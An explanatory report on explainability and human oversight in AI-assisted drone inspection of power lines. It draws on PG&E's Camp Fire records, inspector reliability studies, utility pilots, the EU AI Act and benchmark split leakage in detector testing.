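# Explainability and human oversight in AI-assisted visual inspection of power lines and other critical infrastructure

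## How power lines are inspected from the air, and why the AI's findings need checking

Overhead power lines include transmission lines, which carry electricity at high voltage over long distances, often on steel towers, and distribution lines, which carry it at lower voltage on poles to homes and businesses. Over decades outdoors, metal wears and rusts, wood rots, and insulators crack, and the utility that owns the line has to find the damage before a part fails. Inspectors traditionally looked for damage on foot, by climbing, or from a helicopter. Utilities now also photograph their towers and poles with drones, so one crew collects the images and someone else examines them later on a screen.

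*Transmission and Distribution AI*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, reports that utilities can now collect inspection images faster than they can analyse them, and commonly still review them by hand. So utilities have begun to try AI models that find components in a photograph and mark the ones that look damaged. Here, human oversight means that a qualified person checks the model's findings, and explainability means that the software gives that person some indication of why the model reported them. Whether these indications help anyone catch a damaged part is a separate and harder question.

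Much of the public evidence on how line inspection goes wrong comes from one California utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). After its equipment started a series of deadly wildfires, courts and regulators made it open its records. PG&E's error rates may not apply to other utilities, but the inspection steps are much the same elsewhere.

### One tower, from the flight to the repair order

To inspect a steel transmission tower, a drone pilot photographs it from several sides, following a list of views called a shot sheet. Most of the pictures are ordinary visible-light photographs. Faisal, Mecheter and colleagues (2025) point out in their research review, *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection*, that such photographs capture fine surface detail but may not reveal a flaw inside the material.

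A single picture shows a lot of hardware. Conductors are the wires that carry current. Insulators hold each live conductor away from the steel, and hooks, plates and bolts attach the insulators to the tower. A fitting called a splice joins two lengths of conductor. On many structures, a horizontal beam called a crossarm supports the insulators. Lewis (2021), in *Post-processing and AI*, a set of EPRI workshop slides, counted more than 100 kinds of object and more than 100 conditions that an inspection might have to record. Each also looks different depending on the manufacturer, material, light and camera angle.

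The images then go to a reviewer, the qualified person who examines them on a screen and decides what the utility records as a defect. PG&E's inspectors answer a checklist of questions about each structure, using an illustrated guide to what counts as damage. When they find a defect, they create a maintenance tag that records the condition and gives the repair a priority, which sets the deadline. The priorities run from A (repair within a day) through X (a week) and B (about three months) to E (six to twelve months) and F, for less pressing work.

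The priority letter determines how soon a repair is due. Under the manual in force in 2018, a hook that had lost between 30% and 50% of its metal was a Priority E condition with a 12-month deadline, according to PG&E's *Response to Follow-Up Questions re CPUC Report on Camp Fire* (2019), filed with a federal court. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Motion of the Safety and Enforcement Division to Expand the Proceeding Scope* (2019), state investigators treated a hook with more than 50% loss as Priority A. A reviewer who judges a groove in a photograph to be slightly shallower or deeper may therefore be deciding whether the repair is due within a year or within a day.

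Tagging a defect does not guarantee that it will be repaired. In August 2019, a PG&E patrol tagged a bad wooden crossarm for repair by February 2020. The job had its permit and was ready for construction that April, but no crew ever did it. In June 2021 the crossarm, by then rotten, failed and started a small fire. A court-appointed monitor described the case in the report that accompanies the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021). The monitor counted more than 516,000 unresolved tags in mid-2021, with an estimated cost of over $3 billion to clear them.

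Priorities also become outdated while tags remain open. Filsinger Energy Partners, which now monitors PG&E for the state, visited 400 structures with open tags for its *Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), deliberately favouring old tags. It sent 19 tags back to PG&E for review, and PG&E raised the priority of five, all of which dated from 2019 to 2021.

### What a detector returns

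A detector is a model that marks components or defects in an image. It usually draws a box around each one and gives it a label, such as "insulator" or "worn hook", and a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how strongly the model favours that label. Some models return a mask instead of a box, which is a set of pixels that traces the component's outline. In the typical arrangement that Faisal and colleagues describe, one model finds or outlines each component and another then classifies it as good or faulty. Errors can occur at either step, and the second model never classifies a hook that the first one misses. Many research systems detect faults directly, without first finding the components.

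Lewis separates four questions that software can answer about an inspection image: whether it is sharp and properly exposed, whether it resembles another image, what objects it contains and where, and whether an object is defective. Utilities need to know about defects, but in 2021 models covered few of them. In Lewis's example, models existed for only two of the seven listed conditions of an arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges. PG&E has since started its own trials on a range of components.

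A detector gives the tower's hook a score. If the score is above a threshold that the utility chooses, the detector raises a flag, meaning that it reports the hook as possibly defective. With a threshold of 0.5, a badly worn hook that scores 0.3 gets no flag. This is a miss, meaning that a real defect is reported as sound. If a sound hook scores 0.8 because a shadow across it looks like a groove, the flag is a false alarm. People make both errors too, and the same terms apply to them.

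How often either error occurs depends partly on prevalence, the share of inspected items that are defective. Prevalence is hard to determine for hooks. PG&E told the court that it had hundreds of thousands of C-shaped hooks and hanger plates (the plates from which the hooks hang). A search of its records with no date limit found a dozen entries about wear from before the 2018 fire, some of them covering many towers. The tiny prevalence these records suggest is better read as a minimum, because they include only the wear that somebody noticed. Inspections after the fire found 13 dangerously worn hanger plates on a single line, NBC Bay Area reported.

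When defects are rare, the people checking flags may see mostly false alarms. If one hook in 1,000 is worn, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the sound hooks will raise about ten false alarms for every worn hook.

An explanation is anything shown with an output to indicate why the model gave it. For the hook, it might be a box around the groove, a written reason such as "metal loss at the contact point", or a heatmap (a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the output).

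### What each error costs

A false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed defect. If the reviewer lets it through, a crew travels to the tower, perhaps climbs it, and finds nothing wrong. For a utility with half a million open tags, that visit also delays a repair somewhere else. But the company learns of the error when the crew reports back.

A defect the AI misses may cause no harm for years, and in the meantime nobody has a reason to check the part. The next inspection may catch the defect, or the part may fail first and cause an outage or a fire.

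The Camp Fire started early on 8 November 2018, when a worn C-hook broke on tower 27/222 of PG&E's Caribou-Palermo transmission line. The hook held up an insulator, which held a jumper, a live conductor that ran past the tower's steel. When the hook broke, the jumper touched the tower, and the electric arc between them melted aluminium and steel, which fell into dry brush. This account comes from the district attorney's investigation, which The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, filed with the state regulator. The fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in under an hour and a half. It burned 153,336 acres, destroyed about 18,800 structures and directly killed 84 people, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

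According to the district attorney's account, as summarised by The Utility Reform Network, the wear should have been visible for at least 50 years, and scores of employees should have been in a position to see it. It didn't help that one PG&E division looked after the steel towers, another looked after the wires, and each assumed the other was responsible for the hooks.

No one had looked closely at the hook for a long time. It hung about 47 feet above a steep slope. PG&E crews had not climbed the tower since at least 2001, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported from the regulator's findings. NBC Bay Area found that more than two dozen aerial patrols and inspections of the line had missed the worn hook. No drone had inspected the tower, and the latest photographs PG&E could find were taken from a helicopter in 2017 for a programme that maintains the towers' coating. Routine inspection records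 typically included a photograph of a component only if the inspector had seen something abnormal, so anyone checking later had little to re-examine.

State investigators concluded that a climbing inspection could have identified the worn hook and that replacing it in time could have prevented the Camp Fire. The whole inspection programme failed. AI had no part in it, and there is no sign that a reviewer missed the hook in a clear picture. A good detector would not have helped much unless somebody had first taken a close photograph of the hook.

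### How reliable the human inspectors are

The evidence on human inspection makes it hard to justify treating the human reviewer's judgment as the standard for evaluating the detector.

PG&E's court-appointed monitor ran the most direct test of how often reviewers miss problems in photographs of power lines. In 2020, the monitor's team checked the same helicopter and drone photographs that PG&E's reviewers had used to inspect 297 transmission structures. On 83% of the steel structures and 78% of the wooden ones, the team found at least one issue that the reviewers had not reported. In 2021, after PG&E had improved its training and guidance, the team repeated the test with 304 structures, and the shares fell to 47% for steel and 53% for wood.

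The problems were less serious than these numbers suggest. Most were not urgent, such as light contamination on an insulator. Some were errors in filling in the form, and in other cases the photograph was too poor for the monitor's team to judge the part. The team was also only a second reader, with no independent proof of which reading was right, so the report filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California calls the issues "potential exceptions". Still, one of the most common errors across PG&E's inspections was failing to note that a structure stood within 600 feet of a building. Noting this takes little judgment, and the monitor took the failures as a sign of inattention.

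Getting closer to the equipment does not remove the problem. PG&E passed eight other towers before the Camp Fire and found problems on them afterwards. One had been in "overall great condition" ten days before the fire, according to an inspection report obtained by NBC Bay Area. PG&E said the damage might have been new or more visible by the time it was found, or that its enhanced methods might have given a better view. Without photographs from before the fire, it is difficult to confirm or rule out these explanations. There is less doubt about a later case, in September 2023, when a bird's contact with a line electrified a steel pole and a metal fence touching it, and a two-acre fire followed. Filsinger Energy Partners report that PG&E had three tags on that line for fences standing too close, but that its inspections had missed the place where the fence touched the pole.

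For a controlled measurement of how much inspectors' judgments vary, we have to look to highway bridges. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) describes an experiment in which 49 working inspectors from 25 US state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges, all with the same information, instructions and tools. In routine inspections they rated the condition of each part of the bridge on the national scale of 0 to 9, and a single part received as many as five different ratings. *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability* (Phares et al., 2004) reports that 95% of ratings will fall within two points of the average and only 68% within one, which matches a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

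Ratings are a matter of degree, so inspectors can disagree about them without missing a defect. The bridge study's other result is more relevant to the problem of the hook. Agencies order in-depth, close-up inspections to find particular defects, such as cracks in welds. The Federal Highway Administration concluded that inspectors working by eye alone were unlikely to detect those defects, and that an in-depth inspection might reveal nothing more than a routine one. Inspectors' results varied with, among other things, the time they took, their comfort with heights and whether they used a flashlight. In the routine inspections, eyesight and feeling rushed also appeared to matter, and both presumably affect reviewers working at a desk.

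EPRI likewise calls the manual review of line inspection images "time consuming, costly, and subjective", and Lewis says much the same of visual inspection in general. These are informed opinions from people who would like to see the work automated, and neither source gives a figure for how often reviewers disagree. EPRI's stated research aim is to advance autonomous inspection.

Inspectors' mistakes also affect the AI, because detectors learn from images that people have labelled. If those people overlooked worn hooks, the detector learns to classify such hooks as sound, and a test against the same people's findings counts its misses as correct. A utility that checks its detector only against the inspectors' records can't discover the defects that both miss.

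### PG&E's span pilot

A recent PG&E project gives an idea of how much regular inspections can miss. The company's regular drone inspections cover the structures, and in 2024 it began a pilot to find out how best to inspect the conductors between them. In 2025 it extended the pilot to 1,550 spans (the stretches of line between neighbouring structures) on seven lines, about 180 miles in total. Drones photographed the conductor from both sides roughly every 50 feet, closely enough to show individual strands. Reviewers then checked the images for damage to the conductor, splices and other fittings.

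The reviewers created 85 new tags for conditions that earlier inspections had not identified. Seven were urgent (Priority A), six of them in mid-span, while 63 were Priority E and 15 were Priority F. Filsinger Energy Partners report that the reviewers also found 2,044 splices, compared with 774 found by the regular drone inspections of the same spans. If the newer count is right, the regular inspections had found fewer than two in five of the splices.

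The pilot used different and closer photographs, of parts of the line that the regular flights were not designed to cover, so the 85 conditions should not all be counted as misses by the earlier reviewers. Some were probably never in an earlier picture. Others may have been in one but too small to make out, and some may have developed since. An unknown number may have been plainly visible and overlooked. Each of these causes has a different remedy, and only the last depends on how well people or detectors read images. Somebody would have to go back to the old photographs of those 85 places to find out how many conditions were overlooked, much as the court's monitor did with the towers.

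PG&E was still evaluating the pilot in May 2026. It has also worked with the engineering firm Exponent on a larger comparison of drone and traditional inspections. In a conference abstract, Thurston, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Analytics for Asset Management*, describe a statistical analysis of how long equipment survives after an inspection, but give no results. The method is a promising way to count missed defects because it doesn't depend on a second reviewer's opinion.

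### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Suppose a detector flags the hook on our tower with a score of 0.8. Several people may ask why, and they don't all mean the same thing.

The reviewer has to confirm or reject the flag, probably with hundreds more images waiting. To help with that decision, an explanation mostly needs to show where to look. A box around the hook may be enough, since the reviewer can then judge the metal directly. A highlight on a sound part of the tower would mislead the reviewer if the worn hook were elsewhere in the picture.

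A field engineer deciding whether to send a crew cares much more about the hook than about the model. The engineer needs to know how much metal the hook has lost, and whether the photograph is clear enough to justify Priority A, which means sending a crew today, or the job can wait for months. A heatmap helps little with this decision. A sharp close-up with an estimate of the metal loss would help more, even though it shows almost nothing about how the detector works.

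A developer looking for a fault in the model, by contrast, needs to know what the model actually relied on, even when its answer was right. For example, a detector might learn to flag hooks on rusty towers because most of the worn hooks in its training images hung from rusty steel. It could do well in testing and then miss a badly worn hook on a freshly painted tower. An explanation that exposes this is useful to the developer, even if it means little to a line crew.

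Finally, the utility may have to account for its decision to a regulator, possibly years later. The California Public Utilities Commission motion on the Camp Fire lists both a failure to detect the worn hook and a failure to document why repair work on the tower had been delayed. California's rules require utilities to keep records of corrective work for at least ten years. An explanation for a regulator has to cover the people as well as the model: which image the reviewer saw, which version of the detector scored it, what the score was, who dismissed the flag, and why. In December 2019, the federal judge overseeing PG&E's probation asked how closely any drone had inspected the hook before the fire and whether the images were available, but PG&E had no drone images to give him.

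## Deciding what the model does and what the inspector does

The consequences of a flag depend on the job the utility gives the detector. The same model might only name the parts in each photograph, or it might select which photographs the reviewer sees. It could make the same errors in both jobs, but a reviewer could still find a worn hook that the model missed in the first job, while nobody would open that photograph in the second. The table lists five possible roles, roughly in order of how much they leave to the model.

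| The model's role | What the reviewer looks at | Can a person catch a false alarm? | Can a person catch a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels components | Every image | The model reports no defects, but the reviewer may notice a wrong label | Yes, because the reviewer does the whole search for defects |
| Puts urgent images first | Every image, in the model's order | Yes | Yes, but later |
| Proposes defects | Every image, with the model's marks on it | Yes | Yes, by searching beyond the marks |
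| Reads after the reviewer | Every image, at first without marks | Yes, on the second look | Yes, on the first look |
| Removes unflagged images | Flagged images only | Yes | No |

### Labelling components and sorting the queue

PG&E's labelling model, Waldo, picks out connectors (fittings that join wires) in photographs from the company's aerial inspections. PG&E uses at least 14 types of connector, and three of them accounted for 65% of the ignitions that connectors caused between 2021 and 2024. PG&E's records don't show which pole has which type, and the company judged that searching the old photographs by hand would take too long and cost too much. Filsinger Energy Partners report that Waldo has processed about 300,000 poles in areas of high fire threat and identified about 160,000 locations with high-risk connectors.

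In PG&E's tests, Waldo's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, was between 79% and 94% on the three riskiest types. If the test results hold up in use, Waldo is wrong about 10,000 to 34,000 of those 160,000 locations. Precision doesn't measure how many risky connectors Waldo failed to find.

Those misses could matter even though people still inspect the poles for damage. PG&E is exploring whether to use Waldo's results to plan where to clear vegetation around poles that don't currently get cleared every year. If Waldo misses a risky connector, the brush under it could stay, and nobody would have a reason to look again. So even a model that only labels components can leave a hazard in place, depending on what the utility does about poles without a label.

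PG&E is studying a wider range of uses in EPIC 4.22, a research project on automated image analysis. It received about 40 responses from vendors, then tested 14 vendors and roughly 230 models on its own data. The models have to identify components, so that PG&E can correct its asset records, and flag conditions such as cracks and contamination on a sample of components. PG&E requested proof-of-concept proposals in December 2025. Its plans for 2026 included measuring the models' performance within its workflow and having its specialists check the output.

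PG&E says the technology would supplement human inspections, not replace them. One option it is testing is having the model sort the images so that inspectors see urgent problems sooner.

When the model only sorts the images, the harm from a wrong score depends on how quickly reviewers clear the queue. Suppose the badly worn hook scores only 0.3 and its photograph goes to the back. If the reviewers clear the queue in two days, the error causes a two-day delay. If they need two months, a hook that should be replaced within a day stays up for two months. If the next season's photographs arrive before the reviewers finish, some images will never be reviewed, and the utility will have moved to the last row of the table without deciding to. This could plausibly happen at a company with a repair backlog as long as PG&E's. A simple safeguard is to track the age of the oldest unopened image.

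### Proposing defects for a person to confirm

When the model proposes defects, the reviewer opens a photograph that already has boxes on it. Rejecting a false alarm is fairly easy because the box shows where to look. Finding a defect the model missed takes more effort, because the reviewer has to search the rest of the picture after dealing with the boxes, and repeat this on hundreds of pictures where the search turns up nothing. A later section covers experiments on how well people keep this up.

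At ComEd, the electric utility for northern Illinois, a model looks for damage in images, and maintenance inspectors regularly review and correct its output. According to *Automating Grid Analytics*, Innovate Energy Now's write-up of a conference talk about the programme, the model first determines whether there is a pole in the image, then zooms in on components such as crossarms, insulators and lightning arresters, and then looks for damage. ComEd labelled more than 11,000 images to train it. Detection accuracy ranged from 68% to 90% depending on the component, and was lower for less common ones such as arresters. ComEd retrains the model on the inspectors' corrections. Joey Martinez, one of the two speakers, promised that a person would always check the AI's answers.

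An inspector who verifies the model's output will catch wrong boxes, but finding a damaged arrester that has no box is a separate task that someone has to assign. If "accuracy" here means the share of components found, the model could be missing nearly a third of the rarer parts before it even checks for damage. The retraining has the same weakness. If inspectors correct only what the model marked, it will learn from its false alarms but hardly at all from its misses.

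ComEd's programme is still small. CBS News' *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles* (2026) reported in August that it covered 1,500 of 1.3 million poles and used AI that the company built itself. At that size, inspectors can look at every image in full. If the programme grows, they will come under pressure to look only at the boxes.

Newfoundland Power, a Canadian utility, tried a similar arrangement in a 2021 pilot that collected more than 30,000 drone images and used software from Buzz Solutions, a Californian start-up. According to EPRI's *PowerAI Platform for Automated Visual Inspection of Grid Infrastructure* (2021), five work planners used the software to manage and inspect about 5,000 distribution poles, and inspected the images for 275 of those poles themselves. They could change, add or remove the model's labels, so in principle they could correct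 misses as well as false alarms. But they had 100 hours for the project. If that was their combined total, they had at most a little over a minute per pole.

All five planners said afterwards that the vendor had acted on their feedback and that the model's predictions had improved during the project. The vendor's internal benchmarking also showed improvement. Three of the five planners rated the tool "promising to essential" for managing and reviewing drone data. The planners' answers don't measure how many defects the tool missed. The images of the 275 poles could have helped measure this, since people had inspected them too, but EPRI gives no count of what the planners and the model each found. EPRI concluded that assessing the tool's predictive abilities would take longer tests and more detailed analysis.

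Southern California Edison has deployed more models. In its annual report on its wildfire plan, the company says it deployed 11 models in 2025 to detect equipment and defects and started work on eight more (Southern California Edison, 2026). The models deployed since 2023 can together detect more than 90 classes of object and more than 30 defect conditions. The company describes the work as pilots and the defect models as a supplement to the identification of possible problems. It has a ten-year objective to build AI into the analysis of its inspection images, and it tracks progress by the number of image models deployed. This is an odd measure because the number could rise even if the models found nothing that inspectors hadn't already found.

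In a related project in 2025, Southern California Edison processed laser scans of about 4,000 miles of distribution line and identified roughly 400 places where a conductor might be too close to something. Late that year it began checking them in the field. Those visits will show how many of the 400 are real, but not how many places the analysis missed, unless someone also visits stretches of line where it found nothing.

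Two bridge inspection schemes, one from Japan (2026) and one by Bartczak and colleagues (2025), also limit the AI to proposing candidates.

### A second reading after the person's own

In this arrangement, the reviewer inspects the image unaided and records a judgment before seeing the model's output, then looks again wherever the two disagree. The model's task is harder than proposing candidates first, because it has to find what a trained person has just overlooked. The arrangement is less risky, though, because the reviewer has already searched the whole image without being guided by the model's boxes.

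Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of every 100 defects and the model misses 30. If their errors are unrelated, about six defects will get past both. If they tend to overlook the same defects, as many as 20 could get past both, and the model would then catch nothing the reviewer missed. Errors are likely to overlap when the model was trained on labels made by the same reviewers, because it will have learned some of their blind spots.

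A second reading saves no labour, though, because the reviewer still reads every image and must then settle the disagreements. People may also search less carefully once they know a model will check after them. Still, this is the only role in which the utility routinely finds out what the person would have decided without the model, so it is a good way to start even if the utility plans to change the model's role later.

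Some utilities are doing something close to this. One purpose of Southern California Edison's pilots is to support quality review of inspection findings, so the model is used at least partly to check work inspectors have already done. ENWIN, the utility in Windsor, Ontario, is photographing about 1,000 poles from a vehicle and comparing the AI's results with its existing records and with inspections by workers on the ground, according to AM800 CKLW's *ENWIN launches AI-assisted utility pole inspection pilot*. The comparison can expose errors in both the AI's results and ENWIN's own, provided that ENWIN sends someone back to the poles where they disagree. Jim Brown, its chief operations officer for electricity, acknowledged that the vehicle can't reach poles in backyards and that a picture can't show decay inside the wood, which the company finds by drilling.

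### Removing unflagged images from human review

The largest savings come from letting reviewers skip the images that the model doesn't flag. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose a utility has 100,000 photographs, each of one component, and 100 of the components are defective. The detector finds 90 of the defects and wrongly flags 1% of the sound components. Reviewers then open 1,089 images instead of 100,000 and find 90 defects, but miss the other ten, which are among the 98,911 images that nobody opens.

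If the reviewers judged all 1,089 of their images correctly, the utility's records would look excellent but would not show the ten missed defects. A person who opened discarded images at random would have to look at nearly 10,000, on average, to find each defect. A utility that works this way therefore needs a plan for sampling unflagged images, which the later section on auditing discusses.

An image can also go unflagged because it is blurred or because the hook is out of the frame. At the moment, a person is supposed to notice this. PG&E, in a solicitation for contractors to review its aerial images, requires them to check image quality as well as fill in the inspection form. If the model discards an image because it finds no damage, some other check has to establish that the part was visible.

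No utility discussed here says that it has stopped looking at unflagged images of its equipment, but some vendors' claims suggest a move in that direction. Exelon, ComEd's parent company, worked with the consultancy Deloitte and the chipmaker NVIDIA on drones that analyse their own photographs in flight. NVIDIA's *Exelon Leads Utility Innovation With Deloitte in Autonomous Drones* says one potential benefit is filtering thousands of daily photos down to "a select few critical images", which would save operators weeks of sorting. A buyer would need to ask what happens to the rest. A January 2026 press release from Buzz Solutions, the vendor in the Newfoundland pilot, describes the company's customers as moving "from manual tagging to full AI-powered analysis".

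Even the more cautious programmes have reasons to drift in this direction. PG&E hopes, among other things, that EPIC 4.22 will let skilled staff spend more time on the images that need human judgment. The other images would presumably get less time, and a model would have helped to decide which ones they are. Outside equipment inspection, Southern California Edison explicitly aims to replace most ground inspections for tree clearance in high-risk areas with remote sensing by 2033, if the technology proves effective. In 2025, however, it decided against using satellite images because of problems with their quality and accuracy.

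There is a serious case for letting the model remove images from the review queue. Utilities collect photographs faster than people can read them, so without a model, images may go unread. A reviewer with 1,089 images can study each one for much longer than a reviewer with 100,000. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the court monitor's re-reading of PG&E's images showed. A good detector might well miss fewer serious defects than a tired person near the end of a long queue. But a utility can know this only if it has tested both on the same images, including those that neither flagged. Until then, using the model only to sort the queue provides much of the benefit and still lets reviewers catch what it missed, as long as they reach the end.

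### What utility managers say they need in order to trust it

T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports on a panel at a 2026 electrical engineering conference, where managers from three US utilities discussed AI inspection. The moderator, Vikhyat Chaudhry, co-founded the vendor Buzz Solutions, which says it works with Dominion Energy, one of the three utilities. The managers may have been sincere, but they were unlikely to say much about failures on a panel run by a vendor.

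Matthew Rogers, who oversees transmission line inspections at Dominion, wanted the AI built into the company's mapping and asset management systems. This is partly for convenience, but it also helps oversight, because a reviewer can judge a flag better when last year's photograph and the open repair tags appear next to it than when they are in another program. Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company said that adoption takes hold when employees and AI together achieve better outcomes than either could alone. Utilities could test whether the combination does better by measuring the results of the person alone, the model alone and the two together, but none of the programmes described above reports all three.

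Erin Henley of Duquesne Light said that for her company trust "really boils down to repeatability over accuracy", because repeatability gives the end user confidence.

This argument has some merit, because human inspectors' results are not very repeatable, as the bridge experiment showed. If a detector behaves the same way every time, reviewers can learn its typical errors, such as confusing shadows with grooves on one type of hook, and allow for them. Consistency also makes it easier to compare this year's results with last year's, because a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change in the equipment. PG&E makes a similar argument for EPIC 4.22, where it expects the software to reduce variation in what inspections flag by applying the same rules every time.

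But a model can repeat the same miss every time. If the worn hook scores 0.3 today, below the threshold of 0.5, the same model will normally give the same photograph 0.3 tomorrow. If the cause of the low score is general, such as fresh paint over worn metal, the model may miss every such hook on the network, year after year. Two people who each miss 30% of defects would together miss 9% if their errors were unrelated, but a model that misses 30% would still miss 30% if run twice on the same images.

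People also repeat their misses, as the patrols that kept passing the Camp Fire hook did, but a utility can send a different person, or send someone up the tower, and may get a different result. If it uses a single detector, it has to plan for a second, different check, for example by keeping human review of the images or adding a model trained on different data.

Repeatability can also mean either that the software returns the same score for the same file, or that the score stays about the same when the drone photographs the same hook in different light or from a slightly different angle. The first is very easy to achieve, so a utility that wants repeatability should ask for the second, which is more useful. It should ask separately what share of known defects the detector finds, because consistent output may otherwise lead inspectors to trust the model more than they should.

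The panel also agreed that explanations matter especially in inspection, because a utility has to understand why the AI flagged a possible defect before it sends a crew. But when the model misses a defect, it produces no flag to explain, and in most systems nothing would prompt anyone to ask why.

### What the rules require of the people

PG&E's solicitation for image reviewers requires a minimum of two to four years' experience as a lineman or similar, an electrical designer or engineer, or an electrical asset inspector, as well as knowledge of the industry's construction standards. This is a contract term, not a Californian legal rule. The requirement makes sense because someone who has handled worn hooks is well placed to judge a photograph of one. But experience with the equipment doesn't teach reviewers how the detector behaves, so a former lineman may not know that it does badly on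 painted steel unless someone explains this.

The European Union's AI Act covers this second kind of knowledge for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

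Neither article requires a person to look at every image. But removing images from review makes it harder to fulfil the duty to enable people to override the output, because reviewers who can reject a flag still can't overrule the model about a photograph they never see.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). For high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The previous date was 2 August 2026.

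According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Utilities tend to retrain and extend their inspection models regularly, and these changes may eventually add up to a significant design change, which would end the exemption.

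### Is inspection software a safety component?

All of this applies to a European utility only if its inspection software is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald summarise three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines of 2026. The system must be intended for use as a safety component. The use must concern the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including electricity supply. The government must also have designated the organisation that uses the system a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. For a designated electricity company, most of the argument will be about whether the software is a "safety component".

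The draft interprets safety components narrowly, as those that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It excludes systems that merely inform people or make work more efficient, but it includes those that detect maintenance needs which may directly compromise physical integrity if nobody addresses them. That comes close to describing a detector that looks for hooks as worn as the one that started the Camp Fire.

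One of the European Commission's road examples supports the same side. The Commission treats software that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it only recognises them, because a potential collapse might not be detected in time if the software failed. It also describes the software as an extra that the bridge's ordinary management doesn't need, comparable to an emergency button. So a utility can't avoid the high-risk classification just by arguing that its lines could run without the detector.

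The opposing argument is based on the Commission's maintenance examples. The Commission treats a predictive maintenance system as outside the high-risk class because the system is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can operate safely without it. It also excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently, and robots that patrol heating plants and can detect problems but not act on them. The example most like line inspection in form is software that examines photographs of newly installed electricity meters and recommends corrections to a worker, which the Commission considers to have no direct safety function. A utility could make much the same argument about its detector, since it can't switch off a line or replace a hook, a person decides what to do about each flag, and the line's protective equipment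 works whether or not the detector does.

The examples specific to electricity don't settle the question. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. The European Commission also lists anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks, and describes it as lacking a direct safety function. The distinction seems to depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be and what other safeguards are in place. The Commission notes that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

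If that reading is right, the role the utility gives the detector matters as much as the software. When a reviewer reads every image and the model adds suggestions, the utility can easily call the model one precaution among several. But if the model removes unflagged images from review, nothing else examines most of the photographs, and its failure could leave a dangerous defect undetected, much as with the weak bridge. Intended use matters under the Act, so a vendor's description of its product as an aid to human inspectors will carry some weight. But a utility that buys the software on that description and later stops reading the unflagged images should reconsider the legal question, even if the software hasn't changed.

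## Testing the detector and setting its threshold

Whatever a detector's role, the utility needs to know how many defects it misses in the utility's own photographs. The utility can rarely learn this from a vendor's accuracy figure. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) points out that reported results often come from private image collections with few labelled defects, and Faisal and colleagues list robust evaluation baselines among the field's open problems. The utility therefore usually has to run its own test, and small choices in how it runs the test can determine which model appears to perform best.

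In an early test of this kind, EPRI collected 7,000 images of transmission and distribution equipment, recorded which parts were sound, and gave the images to vendors to train their systems. It then tested nine vendors' systems on new drone images. The systems beat random guessing but made many mistakes, according to EPRI Journal's *Can Artificial Intelligence Transform the Power System?* (January 2019). An undated summary, EPRI Journal's *Can Transmission Line Inspection Be Completely Automated?*, puts their performance "well below human analysis". But EPRI's Dexter Lewis reported in T&D World's *Can AI Be the Next-Generation T&D Inspection Technology?* that AI was in some cases 90% effective at finding certain conditions.

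All three accounts can be true, because a system can do well on a few of the more than 25 failure types tested and badly on the rest. None of them gives the misses for each type. The results are too old to be of much use in judging current models, but testing vendors on images they have never had is still the right method.

In September 2026, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues at a State Grid institute in Sichuan, China, published a much more detailed test in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*. They built a benchmark of 56,972 items from InsPLAD, a public collection of drone photographs of power lines. In the items they tested, the model receives a crop, a small picture cut out around one component, and has to judge the component's condition. They compared two kinds of model. Image-only classifiers, here ResNet-50 and Swin-T, take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Vision-language models,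 such as InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, take a picture and written instructions and answer in words, so they can also write out reasons.

The vision-language models' initial lead of 13 to 15 points disappeared when both kinds of model were further trained on the benchmark and tested on the same 2,021 images. The best model of each kind then scored about 97% on whether a part was defective. In the initial comparison, the researchers had scored the two kinds on different test files. The paper explains the lead inconsistently, citing the mismatched files in the introduction and differences in training in the results section.

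### Keeping each tower on one side of the split

To test a detector, a utility divides its labelled images into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is held back from training. If the utility divides them at random, photographs of the same tower will end up in both sets, and the model may be tested on a hook that also appears in its training images. It can then get the right answer by recognising the tower.

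This problem is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues grouped their items by an identifier taken from the filename, expecting this to keep related crops together. They later audited the data and found that 97.7% of the items in the two-way test (defective or sound) shared a source photograph with at least one training item. In the seven-way test, where the model also classifies the type of defect, the share was 99.6%. The scores of about 97% are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would perform on new towers.

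The researchers then retrained two of the models, ResNet-50 and Qwen, on stricter splits and measured the share of items each judged correctly, averaged over six conditions. When the training and test sets had no photographs in common, ResNet-50 scored 96.7% and Qwen scored 92.3%. When the sets had no towers in common, the scores fell to 68.5% and 76.5%. The share of birds' nests that ResNet-50 recognised fell from 97% to 62%.

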